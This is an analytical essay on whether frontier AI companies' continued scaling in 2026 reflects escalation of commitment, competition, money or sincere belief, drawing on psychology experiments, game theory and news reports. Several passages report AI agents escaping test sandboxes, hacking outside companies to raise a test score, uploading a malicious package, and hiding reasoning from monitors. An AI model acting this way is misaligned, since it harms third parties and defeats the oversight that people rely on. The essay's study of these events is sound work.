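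OpenAI's Charter makes a more specific commitment. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as what a typical trigger might be. Most such promises don't include a probability and a time frame. But OpenAI would decide which rivals were safety-conscious, and a company that believes it is the most careful will rarely find that another one qualifies. The commitment also covers only a race that OpenAI is losing to such a rival, so it would not apply if OpenAI discovered that its own work was making the race more dangerous.

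In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". That sentence doesn't specify any observation that would change the belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Safety frameworks do specify observations in advance, but these are about what a particular model can do, and Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. No frontier AI company appears to have said publicly what result would lead it to conclude that its own participation raises the risk.

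### What can psychology add?

In a text quoted by the Hacker News user kouteiheika, Anthropic says it believes it may be building one of the most dangerous technologies in history and is going ahead anyway. It calls this "a calculated bet" and denies that it is cognitive dissonance. The situation does resemble those Festinger described, in which people act in ways that seem to clash with their beliefs. People in that position could relieve the discomfort by deciding that AI is not so dangerous, but Anthropic has not done that. Its share prospectus warned investors of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. If dissonance is at work at Anthropic, it is more likely to raise s than to lower R.

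The evidence for dissonance is weaker than its fame suggests. In the multilab test of induced compliance, which involved 39 laboratories and nearly 4,900 participants, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and whether they had a choice about it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Choice is the part of the theory that would have applied most directly to founders, who chose their work. Writing against one's own opinion was still associated with a change of attitude, so making the case for scaling every week to recruits and journalists may shift a person's opinion, whether or not she was forced to make it. But this result may not carry over to AI companies, because an essay on a university policy takes only a few minutes, and people at AI companies mostly argue for what they already believe.

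Motivated reasoning fits better. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can build a case that would look reasonable to an impartial observer. Such a case is easy to build when it depends on two quantities that nobody can measure. In an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, people tested their saliva with a strip of paper that never changed color. Those who thought an unchanged strip meant they had a medical problem waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. A company could likewise repeat a safety test when the result is worrying but accept a reassuring result the first time.

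In 2019, Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments on politics, with more than 18,000 participants, and found the same unequal treatment of evidence, with people judging identical information more favorably when it suited their side. The reason is harder to establish. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in 2020 that people on two sides also start with different beliefs, and a surprising claim deserves more scrutiny than an expected one. Someone who already thinks Anthropic is careful can reasonably doubt a report that it was careless, even without wanting the report to be false. Schulz-Hardt raised much the same difficulty for the responsibility effect.

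A more alarming version of the theory has not replicated well. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that people who were good with numbers were more biased when they read data about gun control, apparently because they were better at explaining away what they disliked. If so, this would be a concern for companies that employ many mathematicians. In a large preregistered replication, Persson and colleagues (2021) found that people favored results that suited their politics, but found no good evidence that skill with numbers increased this bias.

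The technology analyst Thompson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. This resembles moral licensing, in which people who have done something good, or have only thought of themselves as good, feel freer to behave badly. In a 2009 experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues, 46 students wrote a short story about themselves. Those who had to use words such as "generous" then pledged an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $2.71 for those who used neutral words.

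Blanken and colleagues tried three times to repeat results from that paper, once with 940 people, and failed each time. In 2015 they pooled 91 licensing studies and found a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott later corrected this estimate for publication bias and got either 0.18 or practically zero, depending on the method. So there is little reason to think that doing good makes people worse in general. Thompson's claim might still be true of one company, but the experiments hardly support it, so it would need evidence from that company.

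A company's staff can also be too optimistic as a group even if no individual is biased. Suppose a company raises the risk by half a point, and 1,000 researchers with equally good judgment consider joining. Their estimates of its effect are normally distributed around the truth, with a standard deviation of one point. About 310 of them will think the company lowers the risk, by 0.6 points on average. If they are the ones who join, the staff will consist of people who sincerely but mistakenly believe that the company lowers the risk. Auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often someone who overestimated the item's value.

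This makes agreement among employees weak evidence for the mission argument. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 because he believed that Anthropic's leaders understood the risks and would take costly action to avoid them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and that the founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously and were not trustworthy enough. These are good reasons to join, and there is no cause to doubt them, but the people who held them were also the people with the highest estimates of s.

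### The November 2026 statement and Anthropic's reply

Zarkesh still thinks that Anthropic's leaders are altruistic. He thinks the trouble comes from believing that your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, because this gives you an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and makes it easier to compromise on safety to do so. He was disturbed by how strong a case anyone needed for a decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

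*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made a much blunter version of this criticism on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI yet races to build it first. They accuse it of using safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, warned of a company persuading itself that everyone benefits if it dominates. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

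Critics accurately charge that Anthropic warns of a danger and builds it anyway, but the mission argument was designed to explain that combination, so pointing it out does not refute the argument. The charges about pledges and lobbying matter more, because a company that weakens its own promises gives rivals less to live up to, and one that weakens safety laws could undo much of the good its example does.

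The evidence on these points is mixed. Calvin criticized Anthropic for sharing a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better, and defended the changes to its pledges as necessary for flexibility. He also said Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, California's frontier AI law, when AI regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

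The number of distinguished signers is less informative than it seems. One signer, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Another, Nate Soares, leads an institute that has warned for years that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. The two presumably disagree enormously about R, so they can't share an estimate of how Anthropic changes it. They agree that the company should not have this much power, which is a serious objection but doesn't imply that the company makes a catastrophe more likely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, did make that claim when he told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

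In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. He accepts the mission argument for the sake of discussion and asks what else its believers should be doing. If a race is the only reason to build something dangerous, a company should work hard to end the race, even if that means losing its lead. Amodei's proposals for coordination partly meet this demand, but how far they do depends on how much Anthropic will give up to get them adopted.

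An Anthropic spokesperson answered the criticism by restating the company's strategy of showing that it can build AI carefully, succeed commercially, and get companies to compete on safety. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei described these as ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace.

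Large sacrifices are good evidence that a company's leaders mean what they say, but weaker evidence that the company makes the world safer. Anthropic could give up a billion dollars for safety and still push its rivals to move faster by spending far more on computing power. In the model, Amodei's list belongs mostly to s and Calvin's mostly to a. Calling an expense ordinary business does not remove it from a. Benton (2026), a former Anthropic safety researcher, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. This pressure operates through ordinary business.

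Amodei also made the fair point that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the choices on his list. If the critic treats a safeguard as public relations and its absence as recklessness, nothing Anthropic does could improve the critic's opinion, and that theory is no more testable than an s that rises after every result. Finding a motive also doesn't refute the mission argument, because its conclusion follows if the steps are true and s is larger than a, even if everyone who defends it owns shares. Critics can have interests too, and several of the signers have founded their own AI companies.

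Motives do matter when the public has to take a company's word. Outsiders can check much of the argument, but they depend on the company for much of what they know about s, such as which dangers its researchers found or which releases it delayed. Financial interest and sincere conviction are both reasons to discount that testimony. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei has offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. They could check many of the company's claims about s, but would learn much less about a because most of the acceleration happens at other companies.

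## Is continued scaling escalation, or a reasoned response to competition?

Whether frontier AI companies are escalating is a separate question from whether the mission argument is right, because how people reason doesn't settle whether their conclusion is true. The first step in answering it is to check for the four conditions of an escalation situation: earlier investment, negative feedback, a choice between continuing and withdrawing, and uncertainty about the results of either.

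The companies have clearly invested, and nobody knows how continuing or stopping would turn out. They also have a choice about whether to continue. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the development of its models twice in three months, in July and September. Stopping for good would cost far more than a pause, but the condition requires only that a company can withdraw, even at great cost. The remaining condition is negative feedback.

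### Is the feedback negative?

Frontier AI companies get excellent feedback as businesses. In November 2026, Anthropic raised a record sum in its first public share sale. The same month, METR found that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If the aim is revenue or capability, scaling is succeeding, and a company that continues is not escalating. Continued scaling counts as escalation only if it is judged by safety. Safety is a fair measure because several of the companies chose it themselves, but the evidence on it is mixed.

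The most worrying recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. Developers can't yet guarantee that an AI agent will behave as intended, so they commonly have a second model watch its actions and read its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well such monitors can catch a system that does something wrong. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

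A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures from three tests of AI models. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. In the third test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with below 15% for earlier models.

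The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 45%). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These tests show what models can do when instructed, but give little evidence of how often they would do it unasked. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

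Bowen criticized escalation research because observers supply the standard afterwards. AISI avoided this problem by setting out in May how it expected oversight to erode, before it tracked the results. However, the standard was AISI's, and no company had promised to stop if its models failed to meet it.

There is also encouraging evidence. The British government announced AISI's first report on frontier AI trends in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). Between one generation of models and the next, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. A smaller encouraging sign came from an accident on September 20, 2026, when an OpenAI agent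 in training slipped past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

These results measure different dangers, so they don't cancel out. Resistance to jailbreaks protects against misuse by users, while monitorability matters when the model itself misbehaves. A company can get better at preventing misuse while getting worse at maintaining control, and loss of control is the danger that Amodei and Altman stressed most in 2026. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also concluded that progress had outpaced several of companies' risk management practices. So the feedback on control was negative in 2026, though not bad enough to call the whole course a failure.

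Even clearly negative feedback would not by itself make continuing an error. Under the forward-looking standard, a company has to compare continuing with stopping, and the effect of stopping depends on what its rivals do.

### How continuing can be rational without any bias

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes its title from a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or continue. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B, in arbitrary units.

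| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better to continue whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. Neither company has considered past spending or has a reputation to protect. An outsider who saw both continue after an alarming safety report might well mistake this for escalation.

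Bad news about safety changes the numbers. A disaster would hurt both companies, whichever one caused it, so suppose the news takes 1.5 from every payoff except those for pausing together:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| **A continues** | 2.5, −1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Now A prefers to pause if B pauses, by 3 to 2.5, but it still prefers to continue if B continues. The problem has become one of trust. If *p* is the chance that B will pause, A should pause when

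3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 80%. Worse evidence can therefore make companies willing to stop together while each of them still refuses to stop alone. A binding rule would also work. In the original table, a penalty of more than 2 for continuing would make pausing the better choice whatever the other company did.

The tables show that continuing can be rational, but not that it is. Leaders have to estimate these payoffs, and self-justification could affect their estimates. They would be most tempted to misjudge the 0 for pausing alone, because a leader who has said for years that no company can risk falling behind might not want to learn that pausing would do less harm than that. If a company that paused alone would in fact keep most of its customers and influence, and that outcome were worth 2.5 to it, then pausing would be better than continuing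 against a rival that carried on.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Competition is one of at least four explanations for continued scaling. If the cause is escalation, leaders continue because they chose this course and interpret the evidence to justify that choice. If it is competition, they would like to slow down but would fall behind if they did so alone. Leaders may also continue because growth makes them and their investors rich. Or they may sincerely believe that scaling is best and be ready to change their minds if they see good evidence against it. These explanations lead to different expectations about four events.

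| Explanation | Rivals slow down | A new leader takes over | Safety evidence worsens | A binding pause is on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Keeps its pace and finds another reason | Slows or reviews its plans | Disputes the evidence and invests more | Objects, unless the pause spares leaders from admitting a mistake |
| Race | Slows if it feared losing, continues if it wants to win | No change | Asks for a joint slowdown but won't slow alone | Accepts |
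| Financial incentive | Speeds up to win customers | No change if the new leader has similar shares | Slows only if sales or lawsuits are at stake | Accepts if the pause protects its position |
| Sincere belief | Slows, since it has less reason to hurry | Depends on what the new leader believes | Slows, even alone | Accepts if it thinks a pause reduces the risk |

Several of these motives probably coexist in a company, in different people or in the same person. The predictions are also less definite than the table suggests. For instance, the escalation explanation is consistent with an executive either resisting a binding pause or welcoming it. The Long Island Lighting Company gave up its power plant only after the state stepped in, and an AI executive might likewise be relieved to have a government make the choice.

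The fact that companies keep scaling barely helps us choose among the four explanations, because we would expect it under all of them. Suppose an observer starts by giving each explanation a 25% chance. She thinks a company would continue with 95% probability if the cause were escalation, a race or financial incentive, and with 70% probability if it were sincere belief. When she learns that the company did continue, she should raise her estimate for escalation from 25% to only 27%. To learn more, she has to look at the four events.

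### What the companies did when the safety evidence worsened

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a security test. Altman told reporters that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources from frontier training to safety. On September 25, after the chatbot accident and after other agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites, OpenAI paused again and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes OpenAI's decision three days later to hold back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent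 at its tasks but, in the words of the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI also said it would not restart the training run in which the September accident occurred. It gave up whatever it had spent on that run and began again with a different procedure, which is hard for people influenced by the sunk cost effect to do.

Anthropic reviewed the records of more than 141,000 security test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had got out of the test environment, all during tests by outside partners. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and suspended non-essential training. In November it delayed the first stage of training its next model, called pretraining, by at least six weeks, until January. Eadicicco (2026)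 reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Both companies accepted the bad news and temporarily put less into the course of action that had produced it, which is not what escalation predicts. Fear of lawsuits could explain much of what OpenAI did, since a company whose agents break into other people's computers can face large legal costs. It explains Anthropic's delay less well, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The delay also counts somewhat against the idea that no company can slow down alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

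Whether a six-week delay is substantial depends on what it is compared with. If AI now helps a company improve its models twice as fast, the company could stop all work for six weeks and still make as much progress in twelve weeks as it once did. Anthropic delayed one stage of one model, so the delay probably offset only part of the recent speed-up.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic's releases between May 2025 and February 2026 came 73 to 111 days apart. Adding 14 days to those gaps would lengthen them by 13 to 19%, and adding 60 days would lengthen them by 54 to 82%. These are upper limits, because staff can keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei called the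 shorter period an experiment that Anthropic might extend.

The year's most direct sign of a race came in February, before any of these pauses, when Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models. The promise now applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* treats the change as part of a general loosening under competition. The condition itself also suggests a response to competition, since a company that merely refused to admit a mistake would not need to mention its lead.

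### Did anyone slow down because a rival had?

OpenAI paused in September and later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November but postponed it. A company driven only by money would likely have used OpenAI's pause to pull further ahead, so the order of events is slight evidence for the race and sincere-belief explanations.

It favors them only a little, because the same incidents alarmed both companies, and each may have been reacting to the incidents rather than to the other company. A slowdown unrelated to safety would be a better test. If a chip shortage delayed one company for three months and its rivals then took more time over their own testing, that would be good evidence that fear of falling behind had been driving them. If they rushed to take its customers instead, that would support the financial explanation.

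### Would the companies accept a binding pause?

On July 28, a week after the disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,290. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

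The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for the means to slow down, but not for a slowdown itself. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that prominent people had signed at a much higher rate than other employees, so the letter is not a poll of the staff. This makes it more useful here, since senior people are the ones with decisions to defend. The signers themselves gave the race explanation, saying that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing by itself.

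In early September, Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with others (The News International, *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?*, 2026). When Amodei called for a slower pace days later, Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, responded favorably. Altman said that slowing down would have downsides but would be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

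Within a few months, many of these leaders announced that the industry was moving too fast, which would be odd if they were only justifying past decisions. But their statements are weak evidence against self-justification. Late in September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it led China and meant to keep its lead, and an executive gives up nothing by endorsing a rule that the president has ruled out. No company was offered a binding pause that it could accept or refuse, which would have been the most informative event in the table.

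Conduct on regulation is better evidence, because a company that wants a rule can specify it and fight for it. Amodei proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of frontier development. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would not let compliance shield a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only the appearance of regulation would be unlikely to ask to remain open to lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who generally criticizes Amodei's strategy, strongly agrees with him about state laws and lawsuits.

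OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The industry would raise these limits as it grew more confident in safety. The proposal is stronger in principle than a waiting period because it restricts how capable a model may become, but it is vaguer in practice. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI did not explain who would enforce the limits and gave governments no role in them. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what models gain from reasoning at length.

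Neither company wants the pause in the payoff table. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI will bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. OpenAI thinks it imperative to keep building smarter AI, although *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying he would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. If the leaders mean what they say, a joint pause is worth less to them than the 3 in the table, and they are asking for something in between, a joint slowdown. That may be a considered view about benefits and risks, but one would also expect it from people who have committed themselves to building the technology, and nothing in the public record shows which explanation is right.

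The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, argues that the companies created the race themselves by holding off broad regulation for years, when they could have asked lawmakers to turn their voluntary promises into law. On this view, executives who point to the payoff table helped to set the payoffs. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early paper on how companies could stop together, proposed a scheme for frontier developers based on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. However, companies can't simply agree among themselves to pause. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

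### How much money is at stake?

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion privately, and was worth more than $1 trillion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Each of the seven co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, so a 1% fall in the price costs each of them at least $200 million. The 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, or less than $18 million if the estimate includes the founders' shares.

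Anthropic has a safeguard against these pressures, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But all seven co-founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests.

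The stakes at other companies differ in form. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. That month, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a public listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed the plan. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price also depends on advertising and much else, so its staff have less at stake in any one model. Outsiders also have a stake, since Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI.

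Large stakes give executives a motive to keep scaling, but they don't show that the motive decided anything. Altman told the United States Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and he was scaling as hard as anyone at the time, so an executive doesn't need a personal shareholding to pursue scaling. Investors also don't always punish restraint. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on November 30, the day it announced its delay and its waiting period. One day's price is weak evidence because other news may have moved it, but an executive who assumes that shareholders would never tolerate a delay may be mistaken about another entry in the payoff table.

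Money can also make it easier for a company to stop, just as debt made stopping harder for the Long Island Lighting Company. On the day of the listing, Amodei argued that a stronger financial position strengthened Anthropic's resolve, and he promised to take as long as necessary over safety whatever the business pressure. A company with $81 billion in new money can afford a six-month delay that would have ruined it in 2022. We won't know whether its shareholders will allow such a delay until the first serious conflict between safety and business.

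So far, the record of 2026 best fits the view that company leaders believe the danger is real and will accept delays of weeks because of it, but won't give up their position at the frontier. Competition and money both help explain why the concessions are small. The simple form of escalation, in which bad news leads to more of the same, fits the record poorly. A subtler form, in which leaders accept the bad news but still overestimate how much would be lost by stopping, is harder to rule out.

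### What would a new leader do?

A change of leader would test this directly, because the responsibility effect depends on who made the original choice. A successor who inherited the strategy should be quicker to question it, even though she would face the same pressure from competition and the share price as her predecessor.

OpenAI came close to running this test. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman and then made Emmett Shear interim chief. Shear, a technology executive, had said two months earlier that he favored slowing AI progress considerably. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, many of whom expected to profit from a planned share sale, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The board had complained about Altman's lack of candor, not the pace of development, and Shear had no time to change anything. But the episode suggests that replacing one person may do little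 when staff and investors want to continue, as Ross and Staw's account predicts for a project that has grown old and large.

### What experiments on students can't settle

The experiments' participants were students, online volunteers, card players, and product managers with imaginary projects. Neither the experiments nor the case histories measured escalation inside a frontier AI company.

Staw's experiment also leaves out competition. Participants who moved money away from the failing division gave no advantage to a rival, so we can't use the results to estimate how much of a company's persistence competition leaves unexplained. The experimenter also decided what counted as failure by printing the losses on the page. A frontier AI company can receive good news about its business and bad news about controlling its models in the same week, and its leaders have to decide which to judge the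 plan by.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the closest replication of Staw's work, people whose own choice had failed still gave it less than half of the new money. If executives behaved like those volunteers, they would withdraw a little more slowly than a newcomer would. With a dangerous technology, that small delay might matter, but it is a much weaker bias than a refusal to stop. However, executives have worked on their plan for years and chose it because they believed in it, so their self-justification and their honest conviction could both be much stronger than anything a half-hour task produces.

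A study inside a company is possible in principle, because frontier developers start many projects and training runs, and managers change jobs. Researchers could record what each manager expects before a run begins, decide in advance which results would count as bad, and then compare managers who started a project with those who took over a similar one. All the company's projects face the same rivals and share price, so neither could explain a difference between the two groups. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit would be well placed to collect this data if the company let them.

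## What warning signs can insiders and outsiders look for?

A study of managers inside a company would take years, and staff, directors and the public have to judge sooner. The research suggests eight signs they could look for, none of which proves escalation. A sign is useful only if it is more common in escalating companies than in others. Suppose that 90% of escalating companies lose a senior employee in a given year, but so do 80% of other fast-growing companies. Such a departure then multiplies the odds of escalation by 90/80, or about 1.1. If 40% of escalating companies but only 5% of the others rewrite their targets after bad results, a rewritten target multiplies the odds by eight. Nobody has measured these frequencies in AI companies.

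The closest evidence comes from software projects. A survey of people who audit computing systems, published by Mark Keil and colleagues in 2000, suggested that 30 to 40% of projects escalate to some degree. They compared these with projects that had not escalated, which most case studies fail to do. The best way to tell the two groups apart was how strongly people had felt that they were close to finishing. But the auditors were looking back, and someone who knows that a project escalated may remember more talk of being nearly done.

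### What staff can see

Experiments also support treating "nearly there" arguments as a warning sign. In 1993 Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separately varied how much money had been spent and how much of the work was complete, and found that only completion influenced people's decisions. In a frontier AI company, a team might ask for one more training run because a safety method almost works, or because the next model will be good enough to do the safety research itself. The team may really be close, in which case the remaining cost is small and finishing makes sense. Engineers also often underestimate how long work takes, so a single argument of this kind is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if a team that said in January it was three months from success says the same in September.

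Another sign is that people question bad news more often than good, as in Ditto and Lopez's saliva experiment. Staff at an AI company could compare how often they rerun safety tests after worrying results and after reassuring ones. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models. If staff rerun the test once after each alarm and believe the second result, they will catch only 64% of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.8), assuming the two results are independent.

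Rerunning alarming tests also cuts false alarms from 10% to 1%, which is a good reason to do it. Rerunning reassuring tests instead, and acting on any alarm, would catch 96% of dangerous models but raise false alarms to 19%. Either rule can be sensible, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. Unequal numbers of reruns are therefore strong evidence of bias only if nobody chose the rule before seeing the results.

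### What a board can see

Directors see both the plans managers submit and the results they report later, so they can notice when the success criteria change in between. Bowen's experiments and the Vancouver fair both showed how important it is to set those criteria in advance. In an AI company, managers might propose a project to make models reliably honest and later defend it on the grounds that it produced useful research tools.

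Criteria also change for good reasons. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but the company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company therefore built a new test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did well on the new test too, and OpenAI put it in its highest category of cyber danger. A company looking for an excuse would not have changed the test that way. Changes are among the strongest warning signs on this list when they regularly make the company's record look better and no one wrote down a reason at the time.

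People sometimes openly cite past spending as a reason to continue, as when a manager asks to keep using a training method because the company has spent two years building tools for it. This sign draws on Arkes and Blumer's research on the sunk cost effect. The manager may only mean that the existing tools make the next step easier, so a director can ask her to make the case again using only future costs and benefits. If she can't, that is strong evidence of a sunk cost effect. If nobody cites past spending, that is only weak evidence against the effect, because most executives have learned not to argue that way in front of a board.

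A board can also compare what the company promised for safety with what it delivered. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often set up departments and policies because outsiders expect them, then keep them apart from the daily work. A well-known safety team with few chips would fit that description. But every team in an AI company wants more chips than it gets, and priorities change quickly in a growing business, so the board would learn more by comparing how often managers refuse requests from safety teams and from product teams. Even a large difference wouldn't show why managers favored the products, since competition or money could explain it as well as self-justification.

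### What the public can see

Anyone can check whether a company's published policies include a condition for stopping, which Bowen's work on decision criteria gives reason to look for. But hardly any company in any industry says what would make it abandon its main business, and leaders in a new field may not know what condition to set. The lack of one is therefore weak evidence of escalation. If a company states a condition and then follows it, that is much stronger evidence that it isn't escalating.

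Outsiders can also see departures, though they can't see staff keeping concerns to themselves. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that people unhappy with an organization can complain or leave, and that when the most critical members leave, their complaints go with them. Suppose that 8 of 20 safety researchers think their company is careless, and 6 of the 8 resign. A survey of the researchers would find 40% worried before the resignations and 14% after, even though the company had changed nothing.

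People also leave because of better pay, illness or plans to start their own company. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a count of twelve executives who left OpenAI that year, and the commercial side also lost senior people, including the chief revenue officer after eight months. Safety departures become informative when safety staff leave at a much higher rate than the rest of the company, or when those who leave independently give the same specific reason.

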